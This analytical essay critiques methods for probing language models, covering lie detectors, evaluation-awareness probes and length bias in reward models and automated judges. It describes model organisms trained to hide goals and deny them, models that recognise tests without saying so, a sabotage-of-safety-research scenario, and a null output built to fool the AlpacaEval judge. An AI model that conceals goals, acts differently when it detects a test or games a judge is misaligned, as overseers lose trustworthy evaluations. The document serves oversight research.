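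Using the same prompt for true and false answers does not control for their wording. In the Moon example, the true answer cites "overwhelming evidence and expert consensus", while the false one begins "It's obvious that the government faked". The rules for selecting examples may have strengthened such differences. An automated judge was supposed to reject answers that hedged with words like "evidence" or "proof", yet this true answer passed. If the judge applied the rule mainly to the characters' answers, the word "evidence" would help to predict the label. Training a bag-of-words classifier on the answers would show how close a style detector could come to the 0.976 in the last row.

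### Likelihood, belief and compliance

Von Klinski's team built three more datasets to find out what the failing probes had learned instead of truth. In each one, the false answers have a property that true answers usually have.

*Likelihood* is the probability the model assigns to an answer. In the persona data, the true answer was more probable in 83.1% of pairs, so a detector that used only probability would seem to work quite well. The new dataset uses a game to reverse this pattern. Over 16 rounds, the prompt shows wrong answers earning a point and right answers earning nothing. By the 17th question, the model assigns the wrong answer a higher probability in every example.

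*Persona belief* is what the character thinks. The prompt might say that Nora privately believes 7 × 6 is 13, and that the reply may agree or disagree with her. A probe that follows the character's beliefs would rate "13" as honest.

*Compliance* means following an instruction. The prompt demands an answer in a certain kind of bracket, and the correct number always comes in the wrong kind. For the question "What is 7+6?", the possibilities are:

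| | Answer in round brackets | Answer in square brackets |
|---|---|---|
| **Prompt demands square brackets** | (13): true, disobeys | [11]: false, obeys |
| **Prompt demands round brackets** | (11): false, obeys | [13]: true, disobeys |

Counting brackets does not predict the label if both demands are equally common, but the demand and the answer together determine it, as with the code words that Feng and colleagues added to their inference data. The other two properties also depend on how an answer relates to its context. None of the three is a shallow feature, so word-count baselines alone would not show that a probe depended on one of them. To find out, a researcher has to measure the suspected property directly or build data in which it conflicts with the truth.

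On Llama, eight of the nine earlier probes scored below 0.4 on the compliance test. The ninth scored 0.956, but it failed on the original persona data, where it rated lies as more honest than truths. Results on the Gemma models were less uniform. The probe trained on replies to the same prompt scored 0.032 on Llama, 0.989 on Gemma 3 and 0.355 on Gemma 4.

Passing one of these tests doesn't show that a probe detects truth. In the likelihood game, each question comes with a "factual assessment" that gives the right answer, so a rule that checks whether the reply repeats that answer would score perfectly.

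The three properties don't explain the failures under the shared prompt well. Across the nine earlier probes on Llama, the rank correlation between the shared-prompt score and the score on each of the three tests is between −0.20 and 0.12. The two probes that did best under the shared prompt, at 0.901 and 0.885, scored only 0.032 and 0.105 on the compliance test. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.990 on all three tests but only 0.171 under the shared prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues take the Gemma result as a sign of further confounds they haven't identified.

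The better evidence for their explanation comes from changing the training data. They started with the probe trained on true and false statements in a chat, and added questions with an instruction such as "always answer with No" when the right answer is yes. On these questions, the model assigns more than 99% of the probability to the wrong but obedient answer, so neither likelihood nor obedience can serve as a sign of truth. The shared-prompt score rose from 0.885 to 0.975 and the compliance score from 0.105 to 1.000. The version in the table also includes statements about chemical symbols, which made almost no difference. The perfect compliance score is unsurprising, since the added questions were designed to produce it. The gain on the persona data is more informative, because the training examples contain no personas.

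Even this probe was less reliable for characters from fiction. On Gemma 3 with a shared prompt, it scored 0.693 for a wizard from *Harry Potter*, compared with 0.992 for the conspiracy theorist. The team suggests that models have read so much about these fictional worlds that facts about them have become entangled with facts about the real one.

### The same denial from two models

All the comparisons so far involve true and false answers with different wording. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies et al., 2026) avoided this by comparing two models that say the same thing. Both are model organisms, meaning models that researchers deliberately train to have an unwanted trait. One has a hidden goal and has learned to deny it, while the other doesn't have that goal. When a user asks about the goal, both deny it, but only the first is lying. A probe separated the two sets of denials with an AUROC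 of 0.995. At one threshold, it caught 94% of the lies and flagged 3% of the honest denials.

Testing lie detectors on honest and deceptive denials that match word for word is the strongest reply to the suspicion that they only read surface cues. A text classifier must give identical texts identical scores, so its AUROC on these denials is exactly 0.5, whether it counts words or is a large language model. Beating a bag-of-words classifier rules out much less, because the detector could still be using cues in the text that word counts miss.

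The more closely the denials match, the more fully the test rules out textual cues. Hollinsworth and colleagues describe the answers as identical in one place and the transcripts as "structurally identical" in another. Models rarely phrase a reply exactly the same way twice, and the team's printed examples of denials differ in wording. If the wording also varied in this test, a small cue could remain, which a word classifier trained on the denials would measure.

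The probe's training data also make shallow cues less useful. FIBS ("Falsehoods in Broad Settings") contains 163,016 conversations, half of which end in a falsehood. The team balanced the number of messages and the length of the final reply within each of the dataset's 28 parts. For example, the share of falsehoods in every tenth of the length range had to be within six percentage points of the part's overall share.

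In 39,250 of the conversations, the final reply is a fixed phrase whose truth depends only on what came before. For example, answering "Yes" to "Did you answer accurately?" is honest after a true answer and a lie after a false one. In many other conversations, a model wrote the final reply under an instruction that the team then left out, so the probe can't use it as a cue. Gemma-3-27B and a modified version of it wrote most of the lies produced this way, so a classifier might still partly learn Gemma's style.

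Style can't explain why a probe scores identical denials differently, but a difference between the two models might. Training changed their weights in different ways, so the probe could be detecting a side effect unrelated to lying. In its tests of hidden goals, the team appended the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and subtracted the probe's score for "No" from its score for "Yes". This removes the simplest kind of side effect, one that raises both scores equally.

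The team also compared answers within each model. The eight organisms had goals such as promoting themselves, inventing citations or secretly tailoring advice to the user's gender. Each one answered questions about its own goal, which it falsely denied, and about the others' goals, which it truthfully denied. The AUROCs ranged from 0.63 to 0.997, with a mean of 0.87. The false and truthful denials came from the same model but concerned different topics. A probe that responded only to the topic would average about 0.5, because a topic that raised its score would raise the AUROC for the organism with that goal and lower it for the others.

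Neither comparison rules out a combination of the two. Training a model to hide something about graphics chips might make its activations unusual whenever the subject comes up, even when it tells the truth. One organism, bird-labs, tests this. If its prompt describes the user as an enterprise customer, it steers questions about graphics chips towards a fictional company called Bird Labs, and denies doing so. If the prompt says "free" instead of "enterprise", the model has no such goal and its denial is true.

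The probe was tested on telling these denials apart from honest denials of other goals. For enterprise users, its AUROC was 0.997 and it flagged 94% of the lies. For free users, its AUROC fell to 0.745 and it flagged only 2% of the denials at the same threshold. Both cases used the same model weights and asked about the same subject, so the drop can't come from differences between two trained models. A text classifier could tell the prompts apart by one word, but the word "enterprise" doesn't suggest a lie unless one knows how this model was trained. The AUROC for free users is still above chance, which suggests that the topic has some effect on the probe's scores.

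The probe may nevertheless be detecting something other than falsehood. When the model lies, it is also obeying a rule it learned in training, to conceal its goal, and compliance misled many of the probes in von Klinski's tests. Researchers could use the bird-labs model to separate falsehood from compliance, because it admits its goal when a user gives a certain password, and this admission is a true statement about the same secret.

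A simpler method did about as well as the probe on these organisms. The team asked each model whether it had responded truthfully and compared the probabilities it assigned to "No" and "Yes". The median AUROC was 0.91 for both methods, and self-report scored 0.99 on bird-labs. These models therefore contain information that separates lies from honest denials, and a probe isn't needed to extract it.

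## Experiments that vary format and context separately

An experimenter can change a surface cue and observe the effect, as von Klinski and colleagues did with data that set truth against other concepts, rather than only measure how well the cue predicts a label. Such experiments are useful for studying evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use. If a model behaves well only when it recognizes a test, its safety scores are a poor guide to how it will behave outside tests.

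Developers usually look for evaluation awareness by searching a model's reasoning for remarks about tests, but models don't always mention what they recognize. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple et al., 2026) cites figures from the UK AI Security Institute on two versions of Claude. When the institute asked after an interaction, Opus 4.6 identified evaluations 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. Yet it raised the possibility unprompted in only 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0%. A probe might detect this unmentioned recognition, provided that it isn't just detecting the surface features of tests.

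### Length, special characters and random directions

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, built such a probe for Llama-3.3-70B. They used pairs of short exchanges that ask whether the model is in a test and differ only in the answer. The difference between the average activations for the two answers gives a direction, and the probe scores a prompt by how far its activations point that way. They tested it on prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), some typical of tests and some of real use, and compared it with three controls:

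| Predictor | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Probe | 0.816 |
| Number of special characters | 0.598 |
| Prompt length | 0.584 |
| Random direction in the activations | 0.517 |

The controls are too weak to support Nguyen and colleagues' conclusion that the probe has learned meaningful features of evaluation and doesn't just exploit spurious correlations. Length and special characters are crude measures of a prompt's form that don't capture its wording or the order of its parts. The random direction tests whether almost any direction would separate the two groups, and a probe that detected only format would beat it just as easily as one that detected context. The team also chose the probe's layer, out of 80, by its score on these same prompts, but didn't do this for the random directions.

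The probe's mistakes hint at format too. Among real requests, it classified some mathematical ones as tests, such as a request to find the elements that occur only once in a list. (A person might well make the same mistake.)

*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) reports stronger evidence. Surface form largely predicts which prompts in the usual test data count as evaluations, and a direction built to carry no information about evaluation recovers much of each published score. The paper also finds that different probe prompts rank models differently, which casts doubt on claims that larger models are more aware of tests.

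Random directions are still a popular control. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found a layer with an AUROC above 0.7 in each of six models, and they treat a random-direction control as confirming that the separation between real and test prompts is specific to evaluation awareness. But the real prompts came from WildChat, a collection of user conversations, and the test prompts came from MASK, an honesty benchmark, so a prompt's source predicts its label, as it did in Wang and colleagues' data on harmful requests.

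A prompt's first word can be a hard baseline for a probe to beat. Donnelly's team trained Qwen3.5-27B to add the symbol § to its answer whenever it classifies a prompt as an evaluation, which gives a label for each prompt. Every prompt from BBH, a reasoning benchmark, begins with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicts the symbol with an AUROC of 0.973. One earlier probe scored lower than this on BBH, at 0.931, and was near chance on WildChat, at 0.477. The best of the ten probes had a median AUROC of 0.661 over four sets of prompts.

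### Four datasets instead of two

The usual experiment compares benchmark questions with user messages, so format and context change together. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, added the two missing combinations:

| | Test | Real use |
|---|---|---|
| **Benchmark format** | Questions from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K | User messages rewritten as benchmark questions |
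| **Conversational format** | Opening lines from MuTual, a test of reasoning about dialogues | User messages from ShareGPT |

DeepSeek-V3, a language model, first sorted the user messages by the benchmark they could fit. It then rewrote each suitable message, for example as a question with four lettered options. Its instructions were to preserve the user's intent and not to mention a test.

Devbunova also controlled for length. The benchmark questions had a median length of 248 characters, and the user messages had a median of 113. Devbunova removed most of this difference with histogram matching, dividing the benchmark questions into 30 bins by length and then drawing the same number of user messages from each bin. This left 1,076 texts in each group.

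Devbunova trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B to separate these two groups, then applied it to the other two. Devbunova also trained a second probe on all four. The table shows the share of each dataset that each probe classified as tests, using activations from layer 24.

| Probe | Benchmark questions | MuTual lines | User messages | Rewritten user messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (two datasets) | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
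| Paired (four datasets) | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The standard probe's predictions follow the format almost perfectly. Matching the lengths did not prevent this, because lettered options and other layout features still separated the two groups.

A text classifier trained on the original two datasets would almost certainly also have scored close to 100%, but that would have shown only that the probe could be using format. Rewriting the messages shows that the probe does use format, because the same requests go from 0% to 94.5% when their format changes.

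When DeepSeek rewrote the user messages in a formal academic tone without the benchmark layout, the probe classified almost none of them as tests, so formality alone has little effect. In the multiple-choice rewrites, DeepSeek had sometimes filled in an answer, which hid part of the format's effect. Before Devbunova removed these answers, the probe classified only 55% to 70% of those rewrites as tests.

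It is less clear that 94.5% is an error rate. A question with four lettered options looks like a test, and nothing in the text shows that it began as a real request. Likewise, the first line of a MuTual dialogue may contain no sign of a test. The labels record where a text came from, which a reader may not be able to infer from the text itself. Donnelly and colleagues similarly note that users sometimes test a model themselves, and that a model may treat a benchmark question as an ordinary request.

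Layout may even be a large part of how models recognize tests. When the prompt identified Donnelly's model as one of the models that use the § symbol, it added the symbol to 99.7% of its answers on MMLU but only 5.0% of its answers to HarmBench's plainly worded harmful requests. Devbunova's result therefore shows that the standard probe can't detect a test that doesn't look like a benchmark, which is a serious weakness in a safety tool. Neither probe classified any prompt from HarmBench or AdvBench, another set of harmful requests, as a test. But Devbunova's result doesn't show that sensitivity to format and awareness of evaluation are different things.

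### Whether the paired probe recognizes its sources

Devbunova concludes that the paired probe learned the underlying concept, because format no longer predicts the label in its training data. But the source of each example still predicts the label. Every MuTual line is labeled as a test, every ShareGPT message is labeled as real use, and every rewritten message has passed through DeepSeek. The held-out examples were a random 20% of the same four datasets, so a probe that recognized sources would do just as well on them.

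A linear probe could manage this with three cues. Let *b* be 1 for benchmark layout, *m* be 1 for MuTual's style and *d* be 1 for DeepSeek's style, and classify a text as a test if

z = −1 + 2b + 2m − 2d

is positive:

| Dataset | b | m | d | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| MuTual lines | 0 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| User messages | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Rewritten user messages | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

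This rule classifies all four datasets correctly without using context. I suspect a similar rule explains the 100% on MuTual, since it is hard to see how context alone could identify every opening line of a dialogue as part of a test. Length could also contribute, because Devbunova matched it only between the benchmark questions and the user messages, and the MuTual lines are shorter than either.

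A text baseline on the paired data would test this explanation. If a bag-of-words classifier trained on the same 80% did about as well as the probe, the second row of the results would not be evidence that Llama's activations represent context. A stricter test would hold out a whole source, for example by training without MuTual and testing on it.

Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*. They trained probes on separate contrastive prompts and applied them to Devbunova's four datasets. On ten Gemma models, the best layer's AUROC was between 0.63 and 0.75, and the average over layers was between 0.46 and 0.60. These scores are much lower than the paired probe's. The paired probe may have learned to recognize the sources of its data, or the new probes may have learned a poor direction, and the comparison doesn't show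 which.

Nayan's team also asked models directly whether each prompt came from an evaluation. The best of 32 runs reached an AUROC of 0.622. Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which had scored 0.676 on ordinary transcripts, fell to 0.508 because it classified nearly all prompts in benchmark format as evaluations.

They nevertheless argue that the representation inside the model doesn't depend on format. Their evidence is that a different probe, trained on SAD prompts, kept an AUROC of at least 0.98 on rewritten versions of held-out prompts. On the harshest rewrite, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct's own accuracy fell from 57.5% to 33.8%. But the rewrites only add text at the beginning or end, such as an instruction to reply in JSON or a statement that the assistant is undergoing testing. They leave the original prompt intact, including any words or layout that distinguished the two classes, so a classifier that only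 counts words might also do well on them.

### The same request in another situation

Experimenters can also keep the request fixed and change the situation. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) does this by placing a short note before each prompt, with a note about ordinary deployment as the baseline. On harmful prompts, a note announcing a scored safety evaluation changed behaviour from that baseline more than five times as much as a note saying that responses were logged to improve the service. Another note avoids the words "test", "evaluation" and "benchmark", so that researchers can distinguish an effect of the idea of being evaluated from an effect of those words.

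Donnelly and colleagues changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, and counted how often their model added its symbol:

| Statement in the system prompt | MMLU | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| None about the situation | 99.7% | 5.0% |
| This is an evaluation | 99.9% | 94.3% |
| This is deployment | 98.3% | 3.3% |
| This is not an evaluation | 0.1% | 0.0% |

The questions are the same in every row, so their format can't explain the changes. Merely mentioning evaluation can't explain them either, since affirming and denying it have opposite effects. The statement about deployment has little effect, even on MMLU. Donnelly and colleagues point out that a deployed model can still be under evaluation, so the model may reasonably give more weight to how the question looks.

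For agents, the situation includes the user's behaviour and the results of tool calls. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, separated these from the task. They collected logs of their institute's work with Claude Code, a coding agent, and had a language model summarize each task. They then reran the tasks in a simulation, where another model played the user and made up the tool results. They showed models a real log and a simulated one and asked which was more likely to come from an evaluation.

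The simulation was hard to recognize with ordinary tasks. The best model, a preview of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time, and most did worse than chance. The same simulation became recognizable when the task offered an opportunity to sabotage safety research, so the sabotage tasks themselves probably made the difference. The models' reasoning supports this, as it often included comments on how sensitive and high-stakes the situation was.

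This design covers only three of the four combinations, because the institute had no real logs of such sensitive work. Souly and colleagues argue that suspicion caused by the task may be unavoidable, and that it matters less if the task would cause the same suspicion in real use. The near-chance result for ordinary tasks is encouraging, but it covers only cues that these models associate with tests, and a classifier trained on the logs might find others.

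### Subtracting the label

When researchers can't change the format, they sometimes try to remove its effect statistically. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) did this to test whether a model uses separate internal states for three kinds of reasoning. It used 250 deductive tasks from LogiQA, 250 inductive tasks from ARC-Challenge and 250 abductive tasks (choosing the best explanation) from αNLI. A probe on layer 32 of Qwen3-14B identified the kind of reasoning with 100% accuracy.

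They then used a regression to predict each task's activations from its source dataset, its number of answer options and the length of the model's response. They subtracted the predicted activations from the actual ones and trained a new probe on the remainder. The new probe's accuracy was about 33.5%, compared with 33.3% for guessing, and they concluded that format explains the entire separation.

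The problem is that the first of these features is the label. All the deductive tasks come from LogiQA, all the inductive ones from ARC-Challenge and all the abductive ones from αNLI. A regression on the dataset alone predicts the average activation for each dataset, which is also the average for each kind of reasoning. Suppose that one neuron recorded nothing but the kind of reasoning, with a little noise:

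| Kind of reasoning | Neuron's value on two tasks | Average | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deductive | 0.9 and 1.1 | 1 | −0.1 and +0.1 |
| Inductive | 1.9 and 2.1 | 2 | −0.1 and +0.1 |
| Abductive | 2.9 and 3.1 | 3 | −0.1 and +0.1 |

The neuron identifies the kind of reasoning perfectly, and after the subtraction it contains no trace of it.

The same happens with real activations. Write r for a task's remainder and p_k for the share of tasks in class k. When all of a logistic regression's weights are zero, the slope of its training loss with respect to the weights for class k is proportional to

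(sum of r over class k) − p_k × (sum of r over all tasks)

Both sums are zero because the regression has subtracted each class's average. The loss has no other minimum, so the best probe has zero weights and gives every task the same answer. Adding option count and response length to the regression doesn't change this, since the remainders still sum to zero within each class. (Sahoo and colleagues used ridge regression, which shrinks the predictions slightly and leaves a small part of each average in the remainders.) The probe's accuracy would therefore have fallen from 100% to chance whatever the activations contained.

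Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that including the dataset may remove genuine signal, and they leave a run without it to future work. That run would have a milder form of the same problem, because only the αNLI tasks have two options instead of four, so option count identifies the abductive class. The paper's figure of 33.3% for a classifier that uses only option count therefore looks like a mistake. Such a classifier could correctly label every task in the abductive class and in one of the other two, for a score of 66.7%.

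They are right on the more basic point that a probe for the kind of reasoning and a probe for the dataset have identical labels here. The original 100% is therefore evidence neither for nor against separate reasoning modes, and no analysis of these 750 labels can show whether they exist. The paper's steering experiment doesn't help much, because it used at most 15 tasks. Pushing activations towards another kind of reasoning corrected 40.0% of previously wrong answers, compared with 31.7% for random directions.

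Subtracting format would be more informative on data like Devbunova's, where each format occurs with both labels. If all four combinations of format and label had the same number of examples, subtracting each format's average would preserve the average difference between tests and real use.

### The same template for both models

Format can also differ between two models. To find out what alignment training changed, researchers often give the same prompts to a model before and after training and subtract one set of activations from the other. The trained model normally receives each prompt in a chat template, which uses special markers to show who is speaking, while the base model receives plain text. *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly* (Nakamura, 2026) shows that the measured difference in activations then includes the effect of the template.

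The remedy is to use the template for both models. Nakamura tested this on three pairs of models using 200 harmful requests, and counted the directions needed to capture 95% of the change in activations. The counts below are averages over layers, calculated from the published ratios.

| Model | Directions, templates differ | Directions, same template |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46 | 12 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 34 | 17 |
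| Qwen-2.5-7B | 34 | 16 |

Between half and three quarters of the apparent complexity of the change came from the template.

Even with matched templates, the main direction of change reflected a shift common to harmful and harmless prompts, so it did not reveal what the training had changed about harmful requests in particular. Nakamura compared the main direction with the refusal direction of Arditi and colleagues (2024), which is the trained model's average activation on harmful prompts minus its average on harmless ones. The cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones) ranged from 0.18 to 0.37 with different templates and from 0.18 to 0.39 with the same one.

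Nakamura removed this shift with a difference-in-differences, subtracting the average change on 200 harmless questions from the change on each harmful request. The similarity rose to 0.77 for Llama, 0.86 for Gemma and 0.50 for Qwen.

Part of this agreement is built in. Let T and B be the average activations of the trained and base models. The average difference-in-differences is

\[T(harmful) − B(harmful)\] − \[T(harmless) − B(harmless)\]

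which can be rearranged as

\[T(harmful) − T(harmless)\] − \[B(harmful) − B(harmless)\]

The first bracket is the refusal direction itself. The smaller the base model's difference between harmful and harmless prompts, the closer the match has to be, so the high cosines are not independent confirmation that the method has found refusal. The second bracket is still a useful control because the harmful requests and harmless questions differ in wording as well as in harm, and subtracting the base model's difference removes whatever part of that contrast existed before alignment training.

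## Length-only rewards and reward models

Researchers can also test a shallow explanation by training a model only on the shallow feature. If a reward based only on answer length produces the same improvement as a reward learned from human preferences, the improvement is no longer evidence that the learned reward captures anything more than length. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) ran this experiment on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training chatbots on people's preferences.

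### From preference pairs to longer answers

RLHF has two stages. Developers first fit a reward model, r, to people's choices between pairs of answers. They then train the language model to produce answers with a high value of

r(answer) − λ × (divergence from the starting model)

where the penalty keeps the new answers from becoming too unlike the old ones.

Length enters the reward in the first stage. Suppose a reward model could detect only which answer is longer, and people chose the longer one in 60% of pairs. The best fit to these choices gives the longer answer ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41 more reward in every pair, including the 40% in which people chose the shorter one. This rule predicts preferences only slightly better than guessing, but it lets the model trained in the second stage raise its reward on almost any question by writing more.

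Singhal and colleagues used 7-billion-parameter models to study three datasets. In WebGPT, people chose between long answers to general questions. In Stack, the preferred answer to a technical question is the one with more upvotes. In RLCD, a language model wrote both replies and was told to make one worse.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of always choosing the longer answer | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
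| Accuracy of the reward model | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation of reward with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Mean answer length before RLHF, in tokens | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Mean answer length after RLHF | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |

The correlations are across eight answers to the same question, so they can't be explained by some questions needing longer answers. The reward models also made most of their confident mistakes on pairs where the shorter answer was preferred.

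For the last row, the team sorted answers from before and after RLHF into bands 20 tokens wide. They measured the rise in mean reward within each band and averaged the rises, giving more weight to bands with more answers. On WebGPT, reward hardly rose among answers of similar length, so nearly all of the gain came from writing longer ones.

The 2.0% is rough because few WebGPT bands contained answers from both models. When the team tripled the penalty on divergence, answers averaged 120 tokens instead of 230, and the share was 15.1%, which is still small. Both percentages describe the reward model's scores, and an answer can improve in ways the reward model doesn't measure.

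### Training on length alone

The team then replaced the reward model with a formula:

reward = 1 − |length / L − 1|

The target length L is 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. On WebGPT, an answer of 100 tokens gets a reward of 0.64, one of 156 tokens gets 1 and one of 230 tokens gets 0.53. A further control, with no training, took the longest of eight answers sampled from the starting model. A panel of simulated annotators, built from OpenAI models, compared 500 answers from each system with answers from the starting model. The table gives win rates, with mean lengths in brackets.

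| System | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF with the reward model | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| RLHF with the length formula | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| The same without the divergence penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight answers | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

With 500 comparisons, the standard error of a win rate is about two percentage points, so the first two rows are effectively tied on all three datasets.

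This result is stronger evidence than the correlations. If informative answers tend to be long, a reward model that measured informativeness would also correlate with length. The formula rewards only length, and training on it produced the same measured improvement. The accuracies alone would have been misleading, because the reward model beat the length rule by 17 points at predicting preferences on RLCD, yet this advantage made no visible difference to the trained model.

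Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that the simulated annotators may favour longer answers. This bias can't fully explain the results on WebGPT and RLCD, where keeping the longest of eight samples gave longer answers than the formula but lower win rates. The team suggests that the divergence penalty matters because it discourages repetitive text, so the model has to lengthen its answers by describing things more fully. Without the penalty, the answers on these two datasets were longer still and won less often.

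A reward that measures only length can therefore improve answers in ways other than length. Win rates like these can't establish that a reward model has learned something useful beyond length, though the experiment doesn't show that RLHF merely produces longer answers. The length formula also reflected some human judgment, since the team chose the targets to avoid excessively long answers. On Stack, the longest-of-eight rule did about as well as any training, so length could account for the entire measured gain.

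Longer answers do not score higher on every kind of preference. Scores from the team's harmlessness reward model correlated with length at about −0.3, perhaps because refusals are short. RLHF with that reward did not lengthen the answers.

### What preference data contain besides length

Usable information measures how much a given family of predictors can reduce uncertainty, so it can show how much of a preference dataset length explains. *Data Checklist* (Zhang, Behzad and colleagues, 2024) measured it on SHP, a collection of Reddit comments ranked by upvotes, using fine-tuned versions of the small language model T5. T5 gained 0.117 bits of information about which comment people preferred when given both comments, and 0.066 bits when given only the difference in word count. For a predictor that is equally reliable on every pair, these figures correspond to accuracies of about 70% and 65%.

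Length is therefore informative but insufficient, because the text added another 0.069 bits once T5 had the length difference. On the helpfulness part of Anthropic's preference data, where crowd workers chose between answers written by models, length gave 0.037 bits, less than the 0.079 bits the text added.

Zhang and colleagues also tried to remove the length difference by repeating the shorter SHP comment until it was as long as the other. T5 could still extract 0.031 bits of information, which they take to be independent of length. However, a model can tell from the repetition which comment was shorter, so the 0.069 bits are better evidence that the text contains information beyond length.

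They then removed every SHP pair in which one comment was more than twice as long as the other, which left 110,000 of 199,000 pairs. They trained Mistral-7B on the remaining pairs with DPO, a method that trains a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. Its answers averaged 56.6 words, compared with 108.8 after training on all the pairs, and its accuracy at predicting preferences on unfiltered test pairs fell by only 0.11%. Including the removed pairs therefore roughly doubled the length of the model's answers but barely improved its predictions of Reddit votes. This doesn't show that readers would prefer the shorter answers.

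### Length-controlled win rates

Length also affects the automatic judges that developers use to compare finished models. AlpacaEval gives a model 805 instructions, and a version of GPT-4 compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline model. The win rate is the model's average chance of winning. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, used a regression to estimate what the win rate would be if both models' answers were equally long. It predicts the judge's choice from three terms:

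p(win) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(model + length + instruction)))

The model term measures how much better or worse the model is than the baseline in general. The instruction term allows for the two models' different strengths on different tasks. The length term is

length = φ × tanh((model's length − baseline's length) / standard deviation of the difference)

where φ measures how strongly length affects the judge's choices for that model. The tanh function flattens out, so an answer gains little from being extremely long. After fitting the regression, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and recalculate the win rate.

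Suppose the model term is −0.5, the instruction term is zero and φ is 1. If the model's answers are one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, the length term is 0.76 and the predicted win rate is 56%. Removing the length term lowers the predicted win rate to 38%.

To test the correction, the team asked several models to be either as concise or as detailed as possible:

| Model | Concise, raw | Detailed, raw | Concise, corrected | Detailed, corrected |
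|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 22.9% | 64.3% | 41.9% | 51.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% | 24.6% | 23.0% | 23.2% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4% | 23.2% | 21.6% | 33.8% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% | 24.4% | 18.2% | 30.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4% | 12.8% | 15.8% | 22.0% |

The correction worked very well for the first two models. For the other three, the gap between the two prompts stayed about the same in percentage points but shrank relative to their scores. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) similarly found that a single model's corrected win rate ranged from 23% to 29% depending on how long it was told to make its answers.

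Dubois and colleagues also compared AlpacaEval's ranking with that of Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two anonymous models. Across 38 models, correcting for length raised the rank correlation from 0.94 to 0.98. The improvement could be due to chance (p = 0.07), but it suggests that the correction did not remove much of what users value in a model.

Correcting for one cue leaves a judge open to others. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) showed that a "null model", which gives the same irrelevant output to every instruction, could reach a length-corrected win rate of 86.5% when the output was designed to mislead the judge. The best verified score for a real model at the time was 57.5%. The length correction raised the null model's win rate from 76.9% because its output was short. Constant outputs that only asked for a good rating won less than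 1% of comparisons, so the judge failed under deliberate attack rather than in ordinary use. The judge was a 2023 version of GPT-4, so the result doesn't show how well current judges would resist such an attack.

### Whether people want longer answers

The main objection to such corrections is that longer answers are often better. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) argue that longer answers win more often mainly because they contain more information. When they repeated GPT-4's answer three times, the repeated version won less than half of its comparisons with the ordinary answer. A judge that rewarded only length would have preferred the repeated version.

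Hu and colleagues also asked people to compare GPT-4's usual answers with ones it wrote under other instructions. People chose the concise answers over the usual ones 10.8% of the time. The judge's win rate for the concise answers was 16.0% before controlling for length and 35.2% after, so Hu and colleagues conclude that the correction moves the judge away from human preferences.

However, the correction estimates which answer the judge would choose if both were equally long, so votes on answers of different lengths are the wrong comparison. Hu's team also collected more suitable votes by pairing each answer with a GPT-4 answer of similar length. In the table, the "enhanced" prompt asks for detailed, relevant and logical answers.

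| Prompt | People, original pairs | Judge, raw | Judge, length-controlled | People, similar lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% | 29.6% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% | 56.0% |
| Enhanced | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% | 58.9% |

On average, the length-controlled rates differ by 16 points from the votes on the original pairs, but by only 6 from the votes on answers of similar length. The correction therefore works roughly as intended, though it underrates the enhanced answers. Whether to use it depends on whether a developer wants to reward the extra length.

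Comparing answers of similar length also gives a more favourable picture of preference training than Singhal's WebGPT result does. Hu's team compared Tülu 2 models before and after DPO. DPO raised the win rates of the three model sizes by 4.7, 6.5 and 8.3 points on the original AlpacaEval, and by 3.2, 5.1 and 7.0 points against answers of similar length. The opposing answers differ, so the two scales are not identical, but most of the improvement seems to have come from something other than length.

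People tend to rate longer answers higher. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 29,347 answers that 1,396 people had rated from 1 to 100. Up to four models had answered each prompt, which allowed comparisons between answers to the same prompt. Of the 12 text features measured, length had the strongest association with ratings. An increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with a rating 5.6 points higher, compared with 3.7 points for relevance to the prompt and 1.9 for lists and headings.

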